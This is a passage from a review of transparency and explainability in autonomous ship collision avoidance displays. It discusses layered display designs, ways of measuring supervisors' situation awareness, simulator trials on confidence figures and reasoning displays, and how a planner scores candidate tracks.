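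The reason for rejecting the port turn is harder to classify under Endsley's definitions. If the supervisor reads it in a log after the voyage, it meets all her criteria for explainability. If it appears beside the proposed track while the supervisor is deciding, it is current and part of the interface, but it still explains why the turn was rejected. Her definitions don't make clear whether this live version is transparency or explainability. Her 2019 list includes the logic behind a system's behaviour, which is some reason to count it as transparency, but she doesn't discuss rejected alternatives there.

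The CPA shows that a division by content is also imprecise. A CPA of 1.3 nautical miles is a prediction, but it becomes a reason for turning when compared with the 0.38 miles that the ship would get by holding its course. Jose and colleagues use it that way in their explanations. An experienced navigator who sees only the 1.3-mile figure will probably make the comparison without help.

### What the wording means for the trials

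The research programme behind the largest maritime trial discussed here uses "transparency" in roughly Chen's sense. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) describe a transparent system as one that makes clear what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. They similarly introduced their later experiment with 34 navigators, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), as a test of making a system's inner workings visible so that people can evaluate its reasoning.

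The displays that van de Merwe and colleagues designed for this experiment show only indirectly why the software chose a manoeuvre. They present parts of its analysis, such as which vessels it classifies as dangerous and where the ship has room to manoeuvre. A navigator who sees that there is no room to port can work out why the ship is turning to starboard. The published designs don't show which objective decided the turn or how the turn compares with a rejected alternative. Most of what they show would therefore count as transparency for Jose and colleagues as well, despite the broader definition.

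In other research, the difference in wording affects whether a result counts as evidence for transparency or for explainability. The National Academies describe an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people decided whether to use an agent's suggestions, with displays based on Chen's levels. Adding the agent's reasoning to the basic information increased correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection of its suggestions by 12%. Adding uncertainty information then increased correct use by only 2%, but correct rejection by 14%. Mercado's team presented all these gains as evidence for transparency. Jose and colleagues would have to count the gains from showing the agent's reasoning as evidence for explainability.

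The figures also show that telling people how uncertain the agent was hardly changed how often they accepted good suggestions, but made them noticeably better at rejecting bad ones. A single verdict on "transparency" would hide this difference. A ship's supervisor is there mainly to catch bad manoeuvres, so a display that omitted uncertainty could qualify as transparent under a looser definition and still lack the information that mattered most in this experiment. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) similarly notes that, in the wider literature, the effect of transparency can depend on how researchers define and display the information, on the task, and on how they measure performance.

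Trust is a particularly poor measure of success. Chen and colleagues warn against expecting transparency to raise trust, because a supervisor who learns that the software is unreliable in some situation should trust it less there. If navigators report more trust after seeing a new display, the design has succeeded only if the software is reliable enough to justify the increase.

Maritime trials have done the least to test one part of Endsley's distinction, the claim that explanations build mental models. Jose and colleagues gave officers explanations and asked for their opinions within a session of 30 to 45 minutes. The experiment with 34 navigators measured situation awareness, workload and task performance. To test Endsley's claim, researchers would have to explain the software's decisions in one set of encounters, then see whether supervisors could predict its decisions in new ones without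 explanations.

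## What should a transparent collision avoidance display show?

Collision avoidance software produces far more data than a supervisor can read before a turn, so the display's designer has to choose what to show. Van de Merwe and colleagues based their choice on how navigators avoid collisions now and on what a person would need to know if software took over the job. They sorted the chosen information into transparency layers, each showing one stage of the software's processing. The display starts with the planned manoeuvre. A further layer adds the analysis that led to the plan, and another adds the sensor data used in that analysis.

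### Finding out what a supervisor needs to know

Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, calls the method a goal-directed task analysis. The analyst identifies a person's goals, works out which decisions each goal involves, and lists the information each decision requires. Van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators on the bridge and studied the COLREGs. According to van de Merwe's 2023 slides, experts then checked the results in workshops.

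The analysis covered both conventional navigation and supervision, which require different information. In the crossing encounter, for example, a navigator uses the other vessel's bearing, heading and type to decide which vessel has to give way. A supervisor needs these facts too, but also needs to know the software's answer and whether the facts it used were correct.

The navigators could describe their own work from experience, but few people had yet supervised a system like this at sea, so the list of what a supervisor needs is partly a prediction. The list is also not ranked by priority. The analysis established what information should be available, but not how much of it to show or when.

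### Four stages of processing

To organise the list, van de Merwe and colleagues used a model that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. It divides information processing into four stages, and its original purpose was to help engineers decide which parts of a task to automate. Van de Merwe uses it to decide what the software should disclose, and his slides rename the stages to suit ships. Applied to the crossing encounter, they look like this:

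| Original stage | Name for ships | What happens in the crossing | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Condition detection | Radar and cameras pick up the vessel to starboard | Detected objects |
| Information analysis | Condition analysis | The software classifies the encounter as a crossing and predicts a CPA of 0.38 miles | Risk picture |
| Decision selection | Action planning | The software chooses a 40-degree turn to starboard | Planned actions |
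| Action implementation | Action control | The autopilot turns the ship | Progress of the action |

The model has four stages, but there are only three layers, because van de Merwe and colleagues regard the last stage as pure execution, with no information processing to show. Omitting a fourth layer is reasonable as long as the supervisor can see elsewhere whether the ship is doing what the software ordered. On the Manawanui, the order to turn had no effect and the officers misunderstood why.

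One argument for the model is that its steps roughly match how people process information, so people should find the software's work easier to follow when a display presents it in those steps. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) cites research suggesting that people respond faster to automated proposals, and accept more of them, when the software's processing resembles their own. Accepting more proposals is an improvement only if the proposals are good. The review does not settle how suitable the model is for deciding what a display must contain.

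### Why the decision comes first

The software analyses sensor data and then plans a manoeuvre, but the display reveals these stages in reverse order. Van de Merwe and colleagues started from the minimum a supervisor would want to know, which is probably whether the system can avoid the collision. The planned manoeuvre comes closest to showing this. If it looks odd, the supervisor can check the analysis, and if that looks odd too, the sensor data.

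They expected that showing everything at once would overload the supervisor, so their design does so only when all three layers are on. A review by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, gives this expectation some support. In the earlier experiments it covered, a certain amount of information about an autonomous system seemed to help operators, but too much could make them perform worse. However, only two of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed in 2022 found that greater transparency increased mental workload.

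The case for putting the decision first rests on what supervisors probably want, and van de Merwe and colleagues call it only plausible. Some later evidence suggests that navigators like this kind of information. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) built a different set of layers and found that students and licensed navigators preferred the ones that helped them foresee what would happen.

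The main weakness of this order is that a bad plan can look good. If the software has missed the fishing boats north-east of the cargo ship, its planned track will run behind the crossing vessel and into what looks like open water. Nothing about the track would prompt the supervisor to check the sensor data, where the error is.

### A head-on encounter, layer by layer

Van de Merwe and colleagues illustrate the layers with a radar screen on which another vessel is approaching the ship head-on.

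With only the decision layer on, the screen shows the supervisor the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, in three six-minute steps. The letters GW mean that the plan is to give way. A panel on the left lists the ship's current and next actions, including its speed. From this the supervisor can tell that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard.

In Endsley's terms, this layer mainly serves level 3 situation awareness, since it lets the supervisor project where the ship will go. It most directly exposes unsafe plans, such as a turn to port in a head-on meeting or a track that runs close to a third vessel. It also gives an experienced officer a specific plan to disagree with. The COLREGs call for a course change large enough for the other vessel to notice readily, if circumstances allow, and some officers would probably find 12 degrees too little. At 12 knots, a 12-degree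 turn would move the ship only about a quarter of a nautical mile sideways in six minutes.

The analysis layer colours two of the other vessels. The red one is on a collision course, meaning its predicted CPA is below the system's minimum. The software classes the orange one as important during the manoeuvre, though it isn't the main danger. Short labels give the type of encounter and the type of vessel, such as HO for head-on and MV for motor vessel. A marker around the ship shows where it has room to manoeuvre in the next six minutes, and tables at the side give details of the other vessels and the factors behind the choice of a safe speed.

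This layer serves level 2, understanding what the situation means, and can expose a misread encounter. Suppose that in the crossing encounter the software mistakes the vessel to starboard for one that is overtaking, and so plans to hold the cargo ship's course. The decision layer would show a straight track, which could mean that the software had misread the encounter, missed the vessel or judged the passing distance to be large enough. A label reading "overtaking" would show the supervisor that the software had misread the encounter. The vessel type matters too. A cargo ship normally has to keep clear of a trawler that is fishing, whichever side the trawler comes from, so an MV label on a trawler with its nets out would warn the supervisor that the software may apply the wrong rule.

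The input layer puts a green circle around every object the system has detected, along with an initial classification, and adds the state of the ship's sensors to the tables. This information supports level 1, perceiving what is there. A missing circle may be the most useful information on the screen, because it shows that the software has missed an object. With only the other two layers, a supervisor could not tell whether the software had judged an unmarked fishing boat harmless or had never detected it.

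But the supervisor has to know about the boat from somewhere else. If it gives no radar echo, it doesn't appear on the screen, so the supervisor can't notice that its circle is missing. An officer on the bridge might see the boat through the window, but a supervisor ashore would need a camera picture or a call from the crew. The sensor table can help before anyone has seen a particular boat. If it shows that a radar or camera has failed, the whole picture is in doubt, including the parts that look empty, and the supervisor can be more cautious.

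### How far the designers checked the display

Two licensed navigators, one with five years' experience and the other with 19, reviewed the layers in a workshop using five traffic situations, including a crossing in which the ship had to hold its course and another that it resolved by changing speed alone. Van de Merwe and colleagues asked them to say aloud how they thought the system would solve each conflict, rather than how they would solve it themselves, and used their comments to revise the design. Such a review can catch a confusing symbol, but it can't show how well people supervise with the display. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) later tested that in their experiment with 34 navigators.

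The five situations came from a set of 70 that a navy-certified navigator had created in a simulator. To keep the set manageable, van de Merwe and colleagues limited the ship to one conflict at a time and left out bad weather, technical failures and the risk of grounding. The sensor table therefore never showed a failure, so the study did not test whether a navigator would notice one there.

Where such information appears could matter as much as whether it appears. The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues describes three experiments in which Skraaning and Jamieson gave licensed nuclear plant operators more information about the plant's automation. In two of them, the added information included signs of automatic activity next to the components concerned, and the operators responded faster and reported less workload. In the third, the information was on separate displays, and operators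 became worse at detecting when the plant was departing from normal. The review suggests they struggled to watch the plant and the automation at once, and that the extra displays distracted them. But the third experiment also involved more independent automation that ran the whole plant, so the separate displays may not have caused the decline.

The ship design draws the track, colours, circles and labels directly on the radar picture, which is the better practice, but it puts sensor status in a table beside the picture. That is much closer than the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver was, but the supervisor still has to work out how a failed sensor affects the picture. If a starboard camera has failed, shading the area it normally covers would show the effect more directly.

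### Confidence and uncertainty

As van de Merwe and colleagues describe it, the head-on example shows the system's conclusions but not how certain those conclusions are. The interface that Jose and colleagues later based on these layers avoids this problem because their simulation gives the software the exact positions of other vessels. Real sensors don't provide exact positions, and even exact positions wouldn't show what the other vessels will do next.

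A single CPA figure does not show how much the passing distance depends on the other vessel's course. In the crossing encounter, the CPA of 1.3 nautical miles after the turn is based on the other vessel continuing due west. If that vessel heads ten degrees south of west from the start, the CPA falls to about 1.0 mile, while ten degrees north of west gives 1.6. At 30 degrees south of west, it is only 0.3. A display could show the range for a ten-degree variation either way, 1.0 to 1.6 miles, or draw the other vessel's predicted track as a widening band. The designer would still have to decide how large a change of course to allow for, because a band covering every possibility would fill the screen.

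A percentage is simpler to display, but there is evidence that it may not help. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 56 psychology students steer a simulated ship clear of one other vessel, with advice from a program called Caskade. Half the students saw Caskade's confidence beside each recommendation. On the easiest problems that required a turn, Caskade's confidence was 75% to 80%, and its advice was always right. On the hardest problems, its confidence was 65% to 69%, and its advice was wrong 41% of the time.

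The students who saw these figures did not steer more safely or trust the program more than the other group. They followed 75% of its recommendations to turn, compared with 72% in the other group. They also followed wrong advice more often, 61% of the time compared with 51%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment is a weak test of what a ship's officer would do with such a display. The students were novices who worked online and never had to avoid more than one vessel. The percentages also understated how much the quality of the advice varied. From the hardest problems to the easiest, displayed confidence rose by only about ten percentage points, while the share of correct advice rose from 59% to 100%. A student could reasonably have read 67% and 77% as much the same. Uncertainty information did help in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, so the findings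 of Pharmer and colleagues are stronger evidence against this kind of number than against showing uncertainty at all.

A supervisor also can't tell from a single percentage what to do about the software's uncertainty. If the uncertainty is about whether an echo is a boat, the supervisor can look through a camera or ask a lookout. If it is about what the other vessel intends, a radio call may settle it. If it is about how much room a turn will leave, the ship can turn earlier or further. Marking each uncertainty on the item concerned, for example with a dashed circle around a faint echo, would be more useful than an overall score, but it would add to the clutter that the layers are meant to control.

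### The system's limits

A system can produce high-confidence outputs in conditions it was not designed for. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) sets out the terms used in a draft of the IMO code for autonomous ships. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which one function, such as detecting small boats by camera, is designed to work. The operational envelope covers the capabilities and limitations of the whole ship. When a function is outside its design domain, the ship is in a degraded state. When the ship exceeds its envelope, it should enter a fallback state planned in advance.

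If a display only announced a degraded state, the supervisor would have to work out what the ship could still detect. Suppose fog has taken the camera system outside the conditions it was designed for, while the radar is working normally. The supervisor needs to know that the ship can still detect a tanker but may miss a wooden fishing boat, because that determines whether the ship should slow down or post a lookout.

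Limits that a sensor can measure, such as wind speed, are fairly easy to display. The screen can show the current wind, the maximum, and whether the wind is rising. The trend matters because people need time to take over. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which takeovers could be expected to last more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. A ship doing 12 knots travels over 120 metres in that time, so a warning should come before the ship reaches the limit. Other conditions are harder to display. *The Evaluation for Usability Methods of Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2025) found that waves, currents and unstable communications make small uncrewed vessels hard to operate in ways that experience with drones and self-driving cars doesn't fully cover, and calls for designs that make this uncertainty easier to read.

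The hardest limits to show are those that nobody wrote down. A system tested on merchant traffic might meet a sailing regatta in calm weather, with perfect visibility and every gauge in the normal range. Engineers try to catch such cases with out-of-distribution detection, which recognises when current data differ from the data a system learned from. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) proposes doing this with a digital twin, a software model of the vessel. The method could work on ships at any level of autonomy if there are enough operational data. Even then, the supervisor can't tell from a warning of unusual conditions whether the software will cope with them.

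Some limits don't change from hour to hour, such as the assumption that other vessels hold their course. These may belong in training rather than on a screen, since people soon stop noticing a permanent notice. Pharmer and colleagues found some support for teaching people in advance how a system works. In an earlier study, students had followed only 48% of Caskade's correct recommendations to turn left, which went against the traffic rules they had learned. The researchers then added those rules to the factors that Caskade weighed and told a new group of students about the change. This group followed 61%. Because the program and the instructions changed together, it is hard to tell how much the instructions contributed.

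Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed 66 people, about half of them captains or officers of the watch, about a simulated collision avoidance assistant. When asked about its disadvantages, respondents mentioned faulty sensors, GPS jamming and GPS spoofing. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, so a sensor table can show that the signal is gone. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, and a receiver that accepts it will indicate that it is working normally. The supervisor then needs to check the position against something that doesn't depend on GPS. If the display laid the radar image of the coast over the chart, the two coastlines would stop matching as the false position moved away from the true one.

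## Does transparency improve supervisors' situation awareness?

Navigators seem to understand collision avoidance software better when the display shows more of its processing. This was the main result of the experiment with 34 navigators, and the extra information did not add to their workload. Other trials found gains in only some kinds of awareness, or no gains. Few of these trials checked whether people who understood the software better were also better at overruling it when it was wrong.

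### How researchers measure awareness

Researchers usually measure situation awareness by interrupting people and asking what they know about the situation. In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a navigator handles an encounter in a simulator until the researcher freezes the simulation and hides the screens. The navigator then answers questions from memory, and the researcher compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation. An article in Seaways (2024) describes instructors using the same method on trainees, pausing scenarios such as a busy shipping lane or an equipment failure at set points.

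For the cargo ship's crossing encounter, the questions might be:

| Level of awareness | About the traffic | About the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1, perceiving | Where is the nearest vessel? | Which vessels has the software detected? |
| 2, understanding | Which ship has to give way? | Which vessels does the software treat as dangerous? |
| 3, projecting | How close will the other vessel pass? | What will the software do next? |

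A person can do well on the traffic questions and badly on the others. Similarly, the Manawanui's officers knew where the reef was but did not know that the autopilot was steering. A trial with only traffic questions can therefore miss most of what a transparent display is meant to improve.

Some researchers question people while they work, with the screens still on, and time their answers. This method is called the Situation Present Assessment Technique (SPAM). Others ask people to rate their own awareness, often with a questionnaire called the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). No single method is standard, even though better situation awareness is a common requirement for new systems (Mantua, 2023, *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*).

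Whether a study finds an effect can depend on how it measures situation awareness. In one experiment on missions combining crewed helicopters with drones, transparency improved SAGAT scores but had no effect on SART scores. Van de Merwe and colleagues, whose 2022 review includes the experiment, suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared the two question-based methods across 243 studies. Endsley put SAGAT's sensitivity to differences in awareness at 94% and SPAM's at 64%. SPAM's questions also intruded on people's work in 40% of the studies she examined. SAGAT is Endsley's own method, so she has a stake in the result, but a later review supports her. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens et al., 2026) examined 14 earlier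 reviews covering 38 measurement tools and concluded that SAGAT has the most evidence behind it and may be the best current practice, though it has usability problems.

Even a good SAGAT score is an incomplete measure of situation awareness. Critics have called the method a memory test, because a supervisor who can't recall the CPA may know exactly where to find it on the screen. Endsley's review found that the method does not rely too heavily on memory. A harder problem is that the researcher chooses the questions, whereas a supervisor at sea has to think of them unprompted. A navigator who is asked about fishing boats learns that they matter, and after the first freeze, people have a fair idea of what the next one will cover.

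The score also describes only a single moment. It doesn't measure whether the person understands how the software works in general, or what they would have done if the simulation had continued. The method needs a simulator because a real ship can't be paused. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested recordings of brain activity as an alternative that would not interrupt the work.

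### The experiment with 34 navigators

Van de Merwe and colleagues created 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity and asked the navigators to interpret what a collision and grounding avoidance system was showing them. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The designers had sorted these same kinds of information into layers.

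Situation awareness improved with transparency, and workload did not increase. Workload could have risen, since the designers had expected too much information at once to overload people. The participants were trained navigators, whereas in 12 of the 17 earlier experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, the participants were not experts in the task, and most were students or local volunteers.

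Complex traffic reduced the navigators' awareness, added to their workload and slowed their comprehension, however transparent the display was. The exception was level 2 awareness, which is understanding what the situation means. Transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on this level, so navigators with a more transparent display could follow the system's reasoning even in heavy traffic.

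The probable explanation is that the officer can read from a label what they would otherwise have to work out. An officer can work out which of two nearby vessels the software is avoiding, but with six vessels they have to compare six tracks unless the display has already coloured the dangerous ones. Labels can help less with the other two levels of situation awareness, because the officer still has to notice each additional vessel and project its track.

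This explanation also suggests a limit to the finding. If the screen marks the dangerous vessels in red, a navigator can tell which vessels the software treats as dangerous just by reading the screen carefully. Supervisors do need that kind of knowledge. The officers on the Royal Majesty, for example, did not know that the GPS receiver had no satellite signal. But supervisors also need to notice when the software is wrong, such as when it has classified a vessel as overtaking that is in fact crossing. The navigators' task was to interpret the system, so their scores are better evidence of how well they understood the software than of how well they could notice its mistakes.

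Transparency also slowed navigators, who took longer to comprehend the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed the reasoning behind them. The added symbols may have made the plan harder to pick out. Or the navigators may have used the time to check the plan against the reasoning, which people who see only a plan can't do. If so, the delay would be a sign that the display was working.

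Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in applying their results where time is critical. An extra half minute of reading would matter little in the crossing encounter, where the supervisor has 16 minutes before the vessels are closest. But in a narrow channel, a ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 185 metres in half a minute, and it may not have that much room.

### Students and navigators in a second ship simulator

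Madsen and colleagues also used a simulator and measured awareness with SAGAT, but they tested different transparency layers, which used labels, diagrams and simulations of what would happen next. These layers did not improve awareness at every level.

The improvement seems to have come at level 3, projecting what will happen. *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Madsen, 2024), a set of conference slides, lists improved level 3 awareness and better performance with the layers. It also describes the system's projection as the most important information, which fits the participants' preferences. An officer with years of practice finding vessels on radar may gain little from a mark around each one, but can't predict from experience at sea which way unfamiliar software is about to turn the ship.

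The two trials are not fully independent, because Van de Merwe co-authored the paper by Madsen and colleagues. The trials also used different displays, so the second is better read as evidence about which layers help than as a failed replication of the first.

Its more worrying result was a tendency towards passive decision-making, which presumably means that participants went along with the system instead of reaching their own view. But inaction is hard to interpret, because a supervisor who leaves a sound manoeuvre alone has done the job properly. Madsen's slides include refraining from intervention when necessary among the aims or results of the design.

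Suppose two supervisors both allow the cargo ship's 40-degree turn, and both ships pass safely. One supervisor has checked that the software has detected the fishing boats to the north-east, while the other just thinks the track looks sensible. Their behaviour would differ only if the software missed the boats, because the first supervisor would notice. To distinguish supervisors who choose not to intervene from those who are merely passive, a trial has to include bad manoeuvres as well as good ones and record which ones people stop.

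### Confidence figures in a ship simulation

One simulated collision avoidance experiment did include bad advice. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) first reported the test of Caskade in which a confidence figure beside each recommendation changed neither how often students followed the advice nor how much room they left. Their 2025 paper analyses the same 56 students in more detail, so the two papers are one piece of evidence. The experiment measured what people did rather than their situation awareness, which is closer to what a shipping company would want to know.

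A rough way to tell whether people are checking advice is to compare how often they accept it when it is right and when it is wrong. Someone who accepts both equally often is not distinguishing right advice from wrong. In the 2025 paper, the gap between the two rates was 15.6 percentage points for students who saw the confidence figures and 23.2 points for those who did not. The difference may be due to chance, but the results show no sign that the figures helped students catch mistakes.

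The students may already have known what the confidence figures were meant to show. They received a score after every encounter, and Pharmer and colleagues think they learned from these scores that Caskade was less reliable on hard problems. Across both groups, students followed its advice 81% of the time on the easiest problems and 64% on the hardest. A ship's supervisor gets no such score after each crossing, so confidence figures might be more useful to supervisors than they were to these students.

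The safety results are also the reverse of what one would expect. When students accepted wrong advice, their ship passed the other at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels on the screen, but when they rejected it, the average was only about 21. Caskade's advice counted as wrong if the opposite turn was better on a combination of passing distance, efficiency and the traffic rules, so a "wrong" turn could sometimes leave more room. That may not explain so large a difference, and Pharmer and colleagues don't discuss it. This result makes passing distance a doubtful measure of whether students were right to overrule the program.

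Explaining Caskade beforehand produced a more promising result. In the experiment where students were told about the traffic rules among the factors Caskade uses, they followed 68% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 85% in an earlier study. They also followed more of its correct advice to turn left. The confidence figures had not improved responses to both good and bad advice. However, each student received only four wrong recommendations, and the program had changed along with the instructions. It is unclear whether the students steered more safely, because the paper's discussion of that experiment says they did, but its general discussion says passing distances were no better than before.

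### A confidence figure is not a reason

Pharmer and colleagues call their confidence figure a form of transparency, which fits the broader definitions. But "Confidence 67%" gives the supervisor nothing to check, because it doesn't show which vessels Caskade has taken into account or what it predicts they will do.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment that tested both kinds of information together. 131 students chose between uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions, helped by a program called the Recommender, which was right 75% of the time. The display always showed how the Recommender had weighed each vehicle's abilities. For half the missions, it also showed which conditions, such as rain, the program had taken into account and their predicted effects on each vehicle. About half the students also saw whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly"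 confident.

The fuller display made the students more accurate in deciding when to follow the advice. They were also faster and reported less workload. The confidence labels had no overall effect. Students did use them, but when a label showed lower confidence, they rejected more of both the right and the wrong advice and were no better at telling the two apart.

This largely reconciles Caskade with the navigator trials. Van de Merwe's display and the Recommender's fuller display both showed specific information that a person could compare with the situation. However, the navigators slowed down when they saw the system's reasoning, while the students sped up, probably because their tasks differed. The students had to combine several figures to find the better vehicle, and the fuller display did part of that calculation for them. The navigators had to understand a plan already on the screen,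 and the reasoning gave them more to read.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, by Mercado and colleagues, describes another experiment with uncrewed vehicles. Each operator completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the software agent's suggestion wrong. A ship's supervisor could face the same situation when another vessel's captain announces a change of course by radio. More transparency improved the operators' decisions without slowing their responses or adding to their workload. Mercado's team did not measure situation awareness, so the experiment supports transparency but does not show that awareness was the reason decisions improved.

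### What earlier experiments add

Nine of the 17 experimental studies in the 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues measured situation awareness. Some found that transparency improved it and some found no effect, but none found that transparency made it worse. None of the 17 studies took place at sea, more than half were military, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176.

The effect of transparency on awareness seems to depend on the kind of information shown. In experiments with uncrewed aircraft, operators' awareness improved when they could see each aircraft's past, present or projected flight path, which is similar to the planned track on a ship's display. In another study, a robot announced what it saw and how it was responding, for example that it was turning because there was an obstacle on one side. Adding that the turn was "in order to avoid a collision" made no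 difference to people's awareness, probably because they could already infer this from the mention of the obstacle.

The person's role matters too. In six of the studies in the review, people responded to proposals, as a supervisor does when approving a track. In five, people supervised a system that acted by itself, and they took over when necessary, as on ships where the software turns without waiting for approval. In the remaining six, they only watched. Transparency had the least clear effect in this last group, where people had no decision that the information could improve.

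The review found that people judging proposals made better decisions with transparency and had no added workload. Only one of those six studies, the helicopter experiment, measured situation awareness, and its SAGAT and SART results disagreed. There is therefore little evidence from other fields about whether transparency improves awareness when the system proposes and the supervisor approves, as Jose and colleagues assume for ships. For people supervising a system that acts by itself, awareness and performance tended to improve with transparency, with some exceptions.

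The most important exception is the third of the nuclear plant experiments. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that making automation visible helped crews when the automation acted on individual components, as interlocks do when they block an action until certain conditions are met. The benefits disappeared when an automated agent carried out procedures across the whole plant during a cold start-up.

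Giving reasons also seemed to help in the second experiment. According to the 2022 review, operators reported better awareness when spoken messages told them what equipment had failed and why, but not when messages covered only what had happened. The operators rated their own awareness using SART, though, so they may only have felt better informed.

A collision avoidance system is more like the agent in the third experiment than an interlock, because it carries out a sequence of steps and its actions affect the whole ship. Skraaning and Jamieson warn against assuming that their good results apply to such agents. The difficulty in the third experiment may have come from the agent's separate displays, which the ship designs largely avoid. But if it came from the agent itself, because a system that runs everything leaves people too little to do, a better-placed display may not help the supervisor.

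The navigator experiment makes the second reading somewhat less likely, since it found gains in awareness for a system that plans whole manoeuvres. But it doesn't rule that reading out, because interpreting 16 prepared situations keeps a navigator busy in a way that watching an automated start-up or an automated ship does not.

### From awareness to intervention

Better situation awareness is only weakly associated with better performance. Bakdash et al. (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers that compared awareness scores with performance. The average correlation was 0.26, which means that awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26 squared). Individual results varied widely, with a plausible range from −0.15, where better awareness goes with slightly worse performance, to 0.60. They caution that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

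Endsley's review rates awareness scores more highly as a guide to performance. But Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object that her synthesis, first published online in 2019, scored and selected results by whether they were statistically significant. In small studies, only unusually large correlations reach significance, so selecting them makes the link between awareness and performance look stronger than it is. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the link as moderate. It also found that, of the factors examined, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness, which fits the differences between roles in the 2022 review.

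Awareness can be important even when the correlation is weak. An officer who forgets the speed of a distant ferry loses marks on a questionnaire but can still avoid a collision. Another may know exactly what is wrong and still act too late or turn the wrong way. Much of what a questionnaire covers is irrelevant to the main decision in a given encounter, and it may leave out the fact on which that decision depends.

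Performance can also improve when the awareness score stays the same. In Skraaning and Jamieson's first experiment, operators detected more deviations and achieved more of their goals with the transparent displays, but their ratings of their own awareness did not change. People judge their own awareness poorly, so it may have improved without their noticing. Those ratings alone would not have shown that the displays helped.

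For ships, the evidence that transparency improves awareness is better than the evidence that it improves interventions. The 34 navigators understood the software better, but they were asked only to interpret it, not to take over from it. Madsen's slides report better performance, while the paper reports passivity. The best evidence that transparency helps people reject bad advice comes from the experiments with uncrewed vehicles, but it is mixed. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites two earlier studies in which the benefit came more from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice. It also cites a study in which people with a more transparent display rejected less of the bad advice.

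The automation in these experiments also made errors far more often than it should at sea. Mercado's agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, and the Recommender and Caskade were each wrong in about a quarter of their recommendations to choose a vehicle or turn. At that rate, reading the display every time is worthwhile. On a ship with reliable software, checking would catch an error far less often, so the gains may well be smaller at sea than in the laboratory.

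## How can a collision avoidance system explain its objectives?

A collision avoidance system can explain a manoeuvre by comparing it with another that the ship could have made and stating what the chosen one does better. On the cargo ship, the system might explain a 40-degree turn to starboard by stating that the turn leaves 1.3 nautical miles between the two vessels, while holding course would leave 0.38. Researchers call this a contrastive explanation. Jose and colleagues generate such explanations from the scores that the planning software has already calculated to choose the manoeuvre.

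People often seem to ask about plans in the form "why A rather than B?" Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans made by software and collected 168 questions about them. About 90% had this form. In 75 of them, the person wanted to know why the plan included an action at all, and in 35, why it included one action instead of another. A ship's supervisor might similarly ask why the ship has to turn at all, or why it should turn to starboard rather than to port.

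### How the planner scores a track

Jose and colleagues used a planner whose design Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro described in 2016 in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*. The planner tries out a fixed set of changes to the route that the autopilot is following. The smallest set that Johansen and colleagues recommend has 13 course changes, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, and four engine settings: normal speed, slow ahead, stop and full reverse. Together these make 52 candidate tracks.

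For each candidate, the planner simulates the ship's track, allowing for wind, current and the ship's response to its rudder. In the simplest version, it assumes every other vessel continues in a straight line. It scores each track, sends the best one to the autopilot, and repeats the calculation five seconds later with new data.

In the version that Jose and colleagues used, the score is the sum of seven penalties. One is for the risk of colliding with another vessel, and two concern the COLREGs. Two more are for departing from the planned course and speed, and the last two are for changing the previous course or speed command. The last two stop the ship from switching back and forth between manoeuvres with almost the same score, which would make its movements hard for other vessels to predict.

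If $S$ is the situation, $\tau$ a candidate track and $F$ the set of costs, the total is

$$\phi(S,\tau)=\sum_{f\in F} f(S,\tau)$$

and the planner chooses the track with the lowest total, written $\tau^*$.

Engineers have to put numbers on some of the COLREGs' vaguest terms to calculate these costs. In the original design, the collision risk from a vessel is zero while it stays outside a set safe distance, $d_{\text{safe}}$. Inside that distance, the risk at a moment $t$ minutes ahead, when the vessels are $d$ miles apart, is

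$$R=\frac{1}{t^{\,p}}\left(\frac{d_{\text{safe}}}{d}\right)^{q}$$

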